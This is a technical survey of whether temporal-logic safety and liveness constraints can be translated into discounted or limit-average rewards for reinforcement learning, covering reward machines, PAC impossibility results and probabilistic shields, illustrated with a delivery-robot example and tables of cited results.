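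This limit assumes that rewards are bounded. If the penalty for a fall at step t were γ⁻ᵗ, it would cancel the discount exactly, and the expected discounted penalty would equal the probability of ever falling. But at γ = 0.99, the penalty for a fall at step 1,000 would have to be about 23,000 times the penalty at the start, and it would have to keep growing without limit, which is impossible for a reward with finite memory.

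The version for reaching a state has the opposite problem, because discounting can make a late success worth little more than a failure. Say the robot has to reach the dock and can either take a door that leads there with probability 0.9 and otherwise locks it out forever, or wait for a lift that arrives with probability 0.001 at each step. Waiting is certain to succeed eventually. But if the dock is worth 1 point on arrival and γ is 0.99, the door is worth about 0.9 points and the lift about 0.09, so the robot takes the door. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, read the theorem as also ruling out translations that preserve near-optimality. The loss of 0.9 in the stairwell example is consistent with that reading.

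This theorem supports Jansen and colleagues' claim better than the counterexamples they cited, because it covers every bounded discounted reward rather than one way of constructing a reward, and it applies to the simple constraints that their shield enforces. But it appeared two years after the claim, and it does not apply to requirements with a time limit. For "stay out of the stairwell for 1,000 steps", a reward that counts steps can give 1 point at step 1,000 to every run that has complied. All successful runs receive the point at the same step, so discounting reduces its value equally for each of them, and the best policy for the reward is also the best for the requirement. Bozkurt and colleagues also note that time-bounded formulas translate directly into rewards.

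### Limit-average rewards and a single visit

Limit-average reward does not weight early steps more heavily than later ones, so it avoids this failure. If the agent gets 1 point per step until it first enters the stairwell, the expected average is 0.9 for the annexe and 0 for the landing. For "reach the dock", the designer gives 0 points per step before the first arrival and 1 point per step afterwards. Alur and colleagues prove that these rewards give an optimality-preserving translation, since each policy's expected average equals its probability of satisfying the constraint.

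Both rewards depend on whether something has already happened, so computing them requires memory. A reward machine provides this memory. It has a finite set of internal states, a rule for moving between them after each transition, and a rule that sets the reward for a transition according to the current internal state. Each of the two rewards needs two internal states.

A reward without memory cannot express every temporal-logic constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al.) proves this with the requirement to visit the charger exactly once. Suppose such a reward gives r points for each step of waiting in the lobby. A robot that visits the charger once and then waits in the lobby forever averages r, because a single visit does not affect the long-run average. A robot that waits in the lobby forever without visiting the charger also averages r. If the first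 policy is optimal for the reward, so is the second, even though it violates the requirement.

This example is deterministic, so even a designer who knew every transition probability could not find a suitable reward. A machine that counts visits as 0, 1 or "more than one" solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 at each step while the count is 1.

Memoryless rewards can fail even when the robot needs no memory to succeed. In an example equivalent to one from Le and colleagues, a robot has to return to a dock infinitely often. It can wait in the lobby, where a lift occasionally takes it to a dock and back, or take a door that usually leads to a dock where it can stay but sometimes leads to a locked room.

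If the lift never came and the door always worked, only the door would satisfy the requirement, so a step at that dock would have to earn more reward than a step in the lobby. Now suppose the lift comes once in 10,000 steps. Waiting is certain to satisfy the requirement, but its average reward is almost exactly that of the lobby. If the door fails rarely enough, using it gives a higher average reward, so the robot takes an unnecessary risk. In this example, the problem comes from not knowing the probabilities, since a designer who knew them could set the rewards accordingly.

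### Machines that see only labels

Memory seems an obvious remedy for the lift. A reward machine could give 1 point per step for the 100 steps after each visit to a dock. A robot that returns every 10 steps, or every 90, would then average 1 point per step, the same as one that never leaves.

But a robot that returns to the dock every 10,000 steps earns an average reward of only 0.01. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of staying at the dock forever earns 0.9 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward will take the gamble. With a longer counter, the same problem arises when the gaps between visits are longer.

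Alur and colleagues prove that this happens to every reward machine that receives only labels, such as whether the robot is at the dock, and not the robot's position or action. Such a machine has finitely many internal states, so if the robot stays away for long enough, the machine must enter a loop of states. The average reward on a loop where the robot is always at the dock must exceed the average on a loop where it never is, or the machine would fail in simple environments that offer only those two options. Because there are finitely many loops, this difference has a minimum size. An environment can then keep the robot away for so long between visits that the robot's average reward is barely above that of never visiting. A gamble on staying at the dock earns more than these rare visits if its chance of failure is small enough.

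The theorem rules out a single label-only machine for all environments. It leaves open whether the designer could build a different one for each set of states and actions. Alur and colleagues also left open whether a translation to limit-average reward machines exists if the machine takes states and actions as input.

### A machine that learns which plans work

Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that every omega-regular objective, and so every LTL formula, has an optimality-preserving translation to limit-average reward machines.

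If a designer knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are, a program can still work out the accepting end components, or accepting regions for short, from the product of the environment with a Rabin automaton. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the set of states from which an agent can succeed with certainty depends only on which transitions are possible, so the remaining task is to reach that set.

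The machine assigns one action to each state in an accepting region, forming a plan that keeps passing the acceptance test for as long as the robot follows it. The robot earns 1 point per step while it follows the plan. Once it departs from the plan, it never earns anything again. Rewarding every step in the region, regardless of the action taken, would not be enough. For example, if a robot can stay in the lobby or walk to the dock and back, and has to visit the dock infinitely often, the lobby and dock together form an accepting region. A robot that stayed in the lobby forever would then earn 1 point per step without meeting the requirement.

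If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to find out during the run:

1. It tracks the state of the automaton, as in the product MDP.
2. It keeps a record of every product transition that has occurred so far.
3. It looks for plans that would work if the recorded transitions were the only possible ones.
4. It pays 1 point for each step in a state that belongs to such a plan, and nothing elsewhere.
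5. If the robot departs from the plan, the machine stops paying until the robot encounters a transition that is not in the record.

In the lobby with the lift, the machine gives no reward at first, because waiting has only led back to the lobby. Once the lift has taken the robot to the dock and back, the record is enough to establish that a robot that keeps waiting will keep returning to the dock. Every step after that earns 1 point, whether the robot is in the lobby or at the dock. Waiting therefore averages 1 point per step however rarely the lift comes, while using a door that works 90 per cent of the time averages 0.9.

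The machine can give mistaken rewards for any finite number of steps without changing the limit average. In the earlier dock example, the door eventually jams and locks the robot out. Until then, the record suggests that the robot can return indefinitely, so the machine gives 1 point per step. After the door jams, the machine gives no more points, so the average over the infinite run is zero. The sink reward, by contrast, could reward the robot forever for a few early visits.

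The proof first shows that a policy's expected average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability. A run averages 1 only if it eventually follows one plan forever, and a robot that repeats the same actions forever will, with probability 1, encounter every outcome those actions can produce. If the plan still holds after all those outcomes, it is a real plan, so the run satisfies the formula. The proof then shows that any policy can be modified to follow a real plan as soon as it reaches one, and that the modified policy's expected average reward is at least the original's satisfaction probability. The two maxima are therefore equal, and a policy with the highest expected average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. By the same argument, a policy within 0.01 of the highest expected average reward is within 0.01 of the highest satisfaction probability.

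The average reward over a whole run can reflect a property that no single reward does. A reward machine responds only to finite histories, so no machine can determine at any given step whether the robot will return to the dock infinitely often, but the average can reflect whether it does. This resolves the apparent conflict between the translation and Shao's remark that reward machines can express only finite-horizon properties and are strictly weaker than LTL. The translation also relies on probability. The machine would reward a robot that followed a false plan forever by luck, but this has probability zero.

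The drawback is that the machine needs a separate internal state for every possible record, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of conceivable transitions. Even the charger example, with two positions, two actions and three automaton states, has 24 conceivable transitions and so nearly 17 million possible records. Storing the current record takes only 24 bits, and most records could never occur. But a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each internal state has to start learning again whenever the record changes. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs no record and is about as large as the automaton.

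Le and colleagues also describe a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with γ rising towards 1. The algorithm is compatible with the impossibility theorem for discounted rewards, because a high enough γ gives the right policy in any one environment, and the algorithm never settles on a fixed γ. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the method has no implementation and gives no way to tell when the policy has become optimal.

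### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues (2019) instead keep discounted rewards but let the discount factor vary between states. They combine the environment with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. In accepting states, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1.

A robot that returns to the dock every n steps then has a value of

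(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹).

If γ were 1, this would equal 1 for every n, so the robot would lose nothing by returning rarely. But Bozkurt and colleagues explain that without discounting, Q-learning may settle on wrong values. For example, if every estimate starts at 1, the algorithm cannot lower them. They therefore keep γ below 1 and prove that the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability as both discount factors approach 1, provided γ does so much faster.

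The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these settings, a robot that returns to the dock every second step has a value of 0.999, while one that returns every 1,000 steps has a value of only 0.50, although both satisfy the requirement with certainty. The robot would therefore choose a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of staying at the dock over any circuit longer than about 113 steps.

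Raising γ alone would solve this, but γ_B has to be high too, because even at γ_B = 0.99, a robot that visits the dock 69 times in quick succession and is then locked out forever has a value of about 0.5. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that each environment has a threshold above which γ is sufficient, but as with ζ, the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Alur and colleagues show how to replace several discount factors with one by giving some states a chance of ending the run. Replacing the second discount factor this way, with the values above, would give each accepting state about a 1 per cent chance of ending the run, much like the sink at ζ = 0.99.

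Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on a grid where the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. The robot had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell and never enter an unsafe one. Rewards based on a single Rabin pair had failed on this same formula. From one corner, the shortest path carried a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot took another path that carried no such risk. In a second test, a robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger and fetch an adult if the baby woke. The product of that environment with its automaton had 940 states. These results show that fixed discount factors can work well in small environments, where the robot never needs thousands of steps between visits.

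### Tasks defined by lists of policies

Temporal logic is one way to state a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) covers three others: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of finite runs. For each kind, it gives examples of a task and an environment where no discounted reward without memory can express that task.

One of their examples has two states, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each. Suppose the robot passes two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other. "Left, right" beats "right, right" only if turning left at the first junction is worth more than turning right, but "right, left" beats "left, left" only if turning right there is worth more. No reward can satisfy both conditions unless it depends on an earlier turn. Bowling and colleagues report that later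 work resolved the counterexample with a simple method for constructing the state.

Skalse and Abate give the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal policies for some memoryless reward. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, specified separately from the other states' lists, such that a policy belongs to the set if and only if it always chooses from those lists. "Always go in the same direction" does not meet this condition, because whether "left" is permitted in one state depends on what the agent does in other states.

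These results require more than an optimality-preserving translation. A designer who needs only one acceptable policy can reward the robot for turning left and then right, and it will learn to do that. The stricter standard matters if the designer wants the reward to leave the choice between acceptable policies open, perhaps because another consideration will settle it later.

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establish that none exists. The algorithms run in polynomial time but require a model of the environment. The paper excludes history-dependent rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. The size of the 2024 reward machine suggests this concern was justified.

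### Robots that never restart

Recent work looks for smaller translations by restricting the constraints and the environments. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) considers absolute liveness properties, which are requirements that no finite past can make impossible to satisfy. Examples are "return to the dock infinitely often" and, for a robot that can always try again, "reach the dock". "Never enter the stairwell" and "visit the charger exactly once" do not qualify, because an earlier entry or visit can make success impossible.

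They also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, which standard algorithms for average reward need to converge. Combining the environment with an automaton can destroy this property, since the automaton may enter a state it can never leave. Their reward machines preserve it, so the robot can learn in one uninterrupted run without returning to the start. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in this setting, including where earlier methods failed.

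The method can also maximise a separate average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the specification. For example, a robot could deliver as many parcels per step as possible while still returning to the charger again and again. But the method's assumptions exclude much of what people usually mean by safety. A fall that wrecks the robot leaves it in a state from which it cannot return, and a rule against falling is not an absolute liveness property.

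Palasamudram and colleagues do not use rewards. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and uses them to calculate a policy that maximises the probability of reaching a target. Since every omega-regular objective can be reduced to reaching a particular set of states, they argue that the approach extends to all of LTL.

### Results by type of reward

In the table, "possible" means that every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the constraint. The row for Abel and colleagues uses their stricter standard.

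| Reward | Memory | Transition probabilities | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, bounded | Whole history | Unknown | Impossible for reaching or avoiding a state | Alur and colleagues |
| Discounted, with two factors | Automaton state | Unknown, but the factors must suit them | Possible for every LTL formula above a threshold | Bozkurt and colleagues |
| Discounted | None | Known | Impossible for some sets and rankings of policies | Abel and colleagues |
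| Limit-average | None | Known | Impossible for "exactly once" | Le and colleagues |
| Limit-average | None | Unknown | Impossible for "infinitely often" | Le and colleagues |
| Limit-average | Two internal states | Unknown | Possible for reaching or avoiding a state | Alur and colleagues |
| Limit-average | One label-only machine for all environments | Unknown | Impossible for "infinitely often" | Alur and colleagues |
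| Limit-average | Machine that sees states and actions | Only which transitions are possible | Possible for every omega-regular objective, with a small machine | Le and colleagues |
| Limit-average | Machine that also records transitions | Unknown | Possible for every omega-regular objective, with an exponentially large machine | Le and colleagues |
| Limit-average | Machine that keeps all states mutually reachable | Unknown, in environments with no dead ends | Possible for absolute liveness | Kazemi and colleagues |

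## What can be learned from a finite amount of experience

A reward can express a constraint exactly and still give no guarantee after a finite amount of training. For example, the limit-average reward that gives 1 point per step until the robot first enters the stairwell ranks policies by their probability of never entering it. But Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee finding the best policy within a bound on the number of steps that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

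### Two bays that look alike

Suppose the delivery robot must never enter the stairwell and starts in the west bay of a storeroom. At each step, it can stay there or move to the east bay, from which it cannot return. One bay has a sound floor, while the floor in the other gives way with probability δ at each step and drops the robot into the stairwell. Apart from the names, this is the environment in Alur and colleagues' proof. The table gives the probability that the robot never falls.

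| Policy | West floor sound | East floor sound |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the west bay | 1 | 0 |
| Move east at once | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin at the first step | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The zeros hold for any δ above zero, because a robot that stays on an unsound floor forever is certain to fall eventually. No policy scores above 0.5 in both columns, because a run that stays in the west bay forever succeeds only if the west floor is sound, and a run that moves east succeeds only if the east floor is sound.

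If δ is one in a million, a robot that spends 100,000 steps on the unsound floor has about a 90 per cent chance of not falling. Unless it falls, its experience is the same as on a sound floor, so the learner can only guess which bay to choose, even though one choice always succeeds and the other always fails.

### Why no algorithm can promise a bound

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee bounds in advance how much experience an algorithm needs. In the version Alur and colleagues use, the algorithm produces a new policy after every step, and the user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability f. With probability at least 1 − f, at most N of these policies fall short of the optimum by more than ε. N can depend on ε, f, the length of the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted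 rewards.

None exists for safety constraints. The proof is by contradiction, and the storeroom can supply the numbers:

1. Suppose an algorithm promises, with probability 0.9, to produce at most 50,000 bad policies. If it keeps the promise, most of its first 100,001 policies are good.
2. Let δ be one in a million. Whichever floor is sound, the robot has at least a 90 per cent chance of not falling in those 100,001 steps. So with probability at least 0.8, the algorithm keeps its promise and the robot does not fall.
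3. Without a fall, the algorithm receives the same data as it would if both floors were sound. In a storeroom with two sound floors, most of its policies must therefore suit a sound west floor with probability at least 0.8, and most must suit a sound east floor with probability at least 0.8.
4. For any ε below 0.5, no policy suits both cases, so these two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The algorithm therefore cannot exist.

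If the algorithm promised a larger N, a smaller δ would defeat it in the same way.

The limit-average reward expresses the constraint, but its value equals the satisfaction probability, so the same argument rules out a guarantee. The argument does not apply to discounted rewards, because discounting makes the choice of bay almost irrelevant. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty on the unsound floor is only about one ten-thousandth of the penalty for a fall, so either bay is nearly optimal. An algorithm can therefore learn a near-optimal policy for discounted rewards with a guarantee, but those rewards cannot express the constraint.

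### Small errors in the model

A property that Alur and colleagues call robustness underlies this result. A specification is robust if a policy that is optimal in a slightly inaccurate model of the environment is also nearly optimal in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust, but Alur and colleagues credit earlier work by Littman and colleagues with showing that safety constraints are not.

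Suppose the robot stands on a landing that never gives way, next to a hatch that always drops it into the stairwell, so it should stay where it is. Now suppose the model wrongly includes a one-in-a-million chance that the landing gives way at each step, and the same chance that the hatch leads to a safe room. In the model, a robot that stays is certain to fall eventually, so the best policy is to use the hatch at once, which always fails in the real building.

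A model built by counting observed transitions would not contain these errors, since it never includes a transition that cannot happen. But it can omit a rare transition that the robot has not yet experienced, as in the storeroom.

The lack of robustness also limits what modifying the environment can achieve, as Hahn and colleagues do by adding a sink. Alur and colleagues consider modifications that a program can simulate without knowing the transition probabilities, taking at most one real step for each simulated step. They prove that no such modification can turn every safety task into a discounted-reward task in which policies close enough to the optimum are also nearly optimal for the original constraint.

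The method receives the same description of the real building and the inaccurate model above, so it produces the same reward and two modified environments that are almost identical. Small differences between environments have little effect on discounted reward, so a policy that is optimal in one modified environment is nearly optimal in the other. If the method worked, using the hatch would therefore have to be nearly optimal in the real building. The proof extends to any fixed number of real steps per simulated step. Alur and colleagues leave open the case where this number is unlimited, but point out that a single simulated step might then take arbitrarily long.

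### Which formulas have a guarantee

The storeroom proof covers one safety constraint. At about the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) settled the question for every LTL formula in their paper *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They prove that a formula has a PAC guarantee if and only if it has a finite horizon, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always decide whether the run satisfies the formula. "Stay out of the stairwell for 1,000 steps" has a finite horizon, but "never enter the stairwell", "reach the dock" and "return to the dock infinitely often" do not.

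Adding a deadline to each visit is not enough. "Always return to the dock within 100 steps of leaving it" is a safety property, but the robot could break it for the first time after a million steps, so no fixed horizon H is long enough to rule out a violation.

Yang and colleagues use an environment in which an agent waits in one state and has two actions. Each action leaves the state with probability p per step, but one leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. Until the agent has left at least once, the learner has no evidence about which is which. If the learner may fail with probability at most f, where f is below 0.5, the number of samples N must satisfy

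N ≥ log(2f) / log(1 − p).

With f = 0.1, the bound is about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. It holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without travelling there first.

To extend the proof to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a run whose success or failure could still be reversed after any number of steps. For "visit the charger exactly once", one such run visits the charger once and then stays away, because a second visit always remains possible. Every formula without a finite horizon has such a run. Yang and colleagues then label the states of an environment like the one above so that the agent satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the goal.

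For formulas with a finite horizon H, the environment can be combined with an automaton so that the agent receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. An existing algorithm can learn this task with a guarantee, but its bound on the number of samples includes terms in H³ and H⁴, and the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

None of these proofs depends on rewards, so the same limit applies to methods that don't use them, such as the 2026 algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, unless they make further assumptions about the environment. The theorems therefore give no reason to replace a reward with another kind of learning objective that has the same meaning.

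They also concern the worst case. In a building where every risk is at least 1 per cent per step, a robot would discover the dangers quickly, but the designer cannot establish from samples alone that the building has no smaller risks.

### Testing 15 learning methods

Yang and colleagues also measured how existing methods depend on the unknown probability. They combined five ways of turning a formula into a reward with three standard learning algorithms, including Q-learning. The five included Hahn and colleagues' sink and Bozkurt and colleagues' two discount factors.

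In the first test, agents had to reach the goal in the two-action environment. Yang and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they trained agents repeatedly and estimated the probability that the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. With Q-learning and two discount factors, this probability rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. The other methods gave similar results, as did a second test on a grid with traps and cells where the agent often got stuck.

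They call the growth in the number of samples exponential, although their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. Either way, a designer who doesn't know p cannot tell from the number of samples whether training has run long enough.

### Guarantees without a deadline

One way around the theorems is to give up the fixed bound. An algorithm converges in the limit if, with probability 1, the value of its policies approaches the optimum as training continues. Alur and colleagues asked in 2021 whether any algorithm does this for all LTL formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that its algorithm, which uses a rising discount factor, does so for every omega-regular objective, and these include all LTL formulas.

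Le and colleagues believe theirs is the first convergence proof for average reward that makes no assumptions about how policies move the agent through the environment. This matters because their translation to limit-average reward generally produces environments in which an agent can become permanently trapped in one part.

In the storeroom, a learner that keeps trying both bays will eventually fall and learn which floor is unsound. If each step takes one second and δ is one in a million, this takes an average of 11.6 days on the unsound floor. Until then, the convergence theorem gives no guarantee about how good the current policy is. In more complicated environments, there may be no single event that resolves the uncertainty.

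### Telling the learner about the environment

A designer can restore the guarantee by supplying information that the learner cannot get from samples. For example, the designer may know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. An unsound floor would then have only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 4,600 steps, so a robot that spends that long in a bay without falling has strong evidence that the floor is sound. Brázdil and colleagues published an algorithm in 2014 that uses such a minimum probability. Other methods require the designer to know which transitions are possible, which in the storeroom would mean already knowing whether the floor is sound.

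*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, there are sets of states that a run can never leave once it has entered and within which it can get from any state to any other. The policy's T is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of such a set twice. The environment's T is the largest T of any policy that depends only on the current state.

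In the storeroom, with δ at one in a million and ε = 0.05, T is about 3 million steps, because a robot on the unsound floor needs that many steps to have a 95 per cent chance of falling. An algorithm that is given T therefore has information about how long a hidden danger may take to appear.

The algorithm treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times in a given state as if it led to certain success. It calculates the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps and updates the model. The optimism makes the agent try actions it knows little about. The algorithm stops when it has tried every action k times in every state its policy can reach within T steps. With |S| states, |A| actions and a failure probability of f, the required number of tries is

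k = |S|²T² ln(2|S||A|/f) / (2ε²), rounded up.

The final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − f. Perez and colleagues also prove that the number of steps on which the algorithm uses a policy more than 9ε below the optimum is polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/f.

In Perez and colleagues' test grid, an agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. With 12 states, 4 actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and f = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and even then it guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. The program took about 40 minutes, and every final policy they observed was optimal. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, a much smaller k was usually enough. The theory therefore seems to require far more experience than these small tasks need. For the storeroom, it would require almost 10¹⁷ tries per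 action.

A designer who doesn't know T can calculate an upper limit from the smallest transition probability, but this limit may be too large to be useful. For 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, it is about 22 billion steps, while the actual recurrence time in the 12-state grid is 19. If the designer underestimates T, the guarantee no longer holds, because the algorithm might stop before a danger has had time to appear.

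An algorithm can also offer a weaker guarantee instead of relying on more assumptions. According to Yang and colleagues, a 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues runs until its time budget expires, then reports how far its policy might be from the optimum. This margin can be as large as 1, in which case the designer learns nothing about the policy.

### Discounting the formula

Another approach changes the formula so that the distant future matters less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. A run then receives a score between 0 and 1 instead of satisfying or violating the formula. "Reach the dock" scores λⁿ if the robot first arrives at step n, and 0 if it never arrives. "Never enter the stairwell" scores 1 − λⁿ if the robot first enters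 at step n, and 1 if it never enters.

This makes a PAC guarantee possible. With λ = 0.99, nothing that happens after 459 steps can change the score by more than 0.01, so a learner can treat the task as ending there. However, the proof adds the whole history of labels to the state, so the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It therefore shows that a guarantee exists, but not that the training would be practical.

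The discounted formula also has a different meaning from the undiscounted one. With λ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to fall at step 459 scores 0.99 on "never enter the stairwell", which is higher than the 0.98 scored by a robot that falls immediately with probability 0.02 and otherwise never falls.

Combining requirements can make the problem worse, because the score for "A and B" is the lower of the two scores. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and never enter the stairwell. If it delivers at step 100, it scores 0.37 for the delivery. If it then falls into the stairwell one step later, it scores 0.64 for avoiding the stairwell. Its overall score is still 0.37, the same as if it had never fallen, so the robot has no incentive to avoid the stairwell after the delivery.

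If every operator has the same discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce the score exactly as a discounted reward. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. The 2023 paper by Alur and colleagues proves this with an agent that waits for a random time and then must divide its remaining time between two goals. The best division depends on the length of the wait, which has no upper limit.

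The rewards that Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues derive from formulas involve a similar compromise once the designer fixes ζ or the discount factors. Yang and colleagues conjecture that PAC guarantees are possible for these relaxed objectives. Even with such a guarantee, the distance between the relaxed objective and the original formula would still depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

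### Setting a horizon

A designer can also require the robot to obey the constraint only for a fixed number of steps. This may barely weaken "never enter the stairwell", since no robot operates forever. Over 1,000 steps, the unsound floor in the storeroom has only a 0.1 per cent chance of giving way, so both bays are nearly optimal and the learner does not need to tell them apart.

Requirements about repetition lose more of their meaning when the horizon is fixed. The 2023 paper on discounted LTL notes that "return to the dock infinitely often" and "eventually stay at the dock forever" then both mean that the robot is at the dock on the last step. A robot could stay away from its dock all day and still satisfy either requirement by arriving just before the end. The designer can avoid this by writing out the intermediate deadlines, but LTL has no short way to count steps. Even "stay at the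 dock for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts, so some researchers use more compact languages for such tasks.

A long horizon also brings back the original difficulty. At one step per second, a robot with a ten-year service life takes about 315 million steps, and the unsound floor will almost certainly give way in that time. The choice of bay then matters as much as in the infinite task, but 100,000 steps of training will still usually end without a fall.

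## Enforcing a constraint outside the reward

Jansen and colleagues, who made the three criticisms of reward engineering, leave the reward unchanged and use a shield to block dangerous actions. Their method requires a model of the environment that already includes the dangers. In the storeroom, for example, the designer would have to know which floor could give way. This avoids the limits on learning from finite experience, because the designer supplies the knowledge that the robot could not get from samples.

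### From a formula to a set of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for a safety formula in four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that enters an error state as soon as a run breaks the formula.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It must allow everything the real environment can do, but it needs no probabilities.
3. Combine the two into a game. On each turn, the environment picks what happens and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the automaton enters the error state.
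4. Work backwards from the error state. Mark every state from which the environment can force a loss on the next turn, then every state from which it can force the game into a marked state, and so on. From the unmarked states, the agent can stay safe forever, so the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of them.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. If the shield intervened only when the tank was about to overflow, it would be too late to close the valve.

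Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model. Every blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model, whatever the agent did afterwards.

The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second method also works for an agent that has finished training. The agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. If the shield's rules stay fixed, the learning problem is still an ordinary MDP, so algorithms such as Q-learning still converge, but to the best policy the shield permits.

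### Allowing a small risk

If every action carries some risk, a worst-case shield has nothing to allow. Jansen and colleagues therefore use probabilities. Let v(a) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve after taking action a, and let v* be the lowest v(a) among the available actions. The shield allows a if

δ · v(a) ≤ v*,

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 0.01 and δ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.02. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

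The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action it can take. But the rule sets no absolute limit on risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, the same δ allows a risk of 0.8. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries any risk. The delivery robot can always wait at the depot, so this shield would stop it from passing the stairwell even if the chance of a fall were one in a billion.

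The rule also assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, illustrates the problem with an agent that must keep its risk of failure over four steps below a limit of 0.1. At each step, the agent can take a risky action that fails with probability 0.1 or a safe one that never fails. The overview's shield, which uses an absolute threshold instead of δ, allows the risky action every time because the agent could still choose safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times fails with probability 0.34. The overview accepts this weakness because shields that take earlier risks into account tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

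Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) do take them into account in *SC2*. Their algorithm adds to each state the safety probability that the agent still has to achieve. An agent that starts with a requirement of 0.9 may take the risky action once. This uses up all the risk it is allowed, so if it survives, the requirement rises to 1 and it has to act safely from then on. The shield restricts the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions, not just the actions, so it can also permit a policy that chooses between two routes at random.

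Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take their constraints from a fragment of probabilistic computation tree logic, in which one requirement on probabilities can contain another. In one test, the agent had to remain, with probability at least 0.9, in states from which it had a probability of at least 0.6 of staying safe forever. LTL cannot express this because it describes one run at a time. They prove that every policy their algorithm uses satisfies the constraint, even during training, and that the best policy it permits earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

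Both results assume the designer knows the transition probabilities that matter for safety. The experiments covered four simulated environments, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states. They compared a strict constraint with a looser one but included no agent trained with a penalty, so they show the method is workable but don't show whether it does better than a penalty in the reward.

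### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues compared agents with and without a shield in Pac-Man and in the warehouse. They first modelled the behaviour of the ghosts or the other fork-lifts by watching how they moved in small layouts. A program then calculated the risk of each action over the next ten steps. In the warehouse, the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

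| Test | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, 1 ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| Pac-Man, 2 ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| Pac-Man, 3 ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| Pac-Man, 4 ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |
| Warehouse | −186 | 420 | 16% | 71% |

The shield raised the score in every test, but the shielded agent rarely or never won against three or four ghosts. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it.

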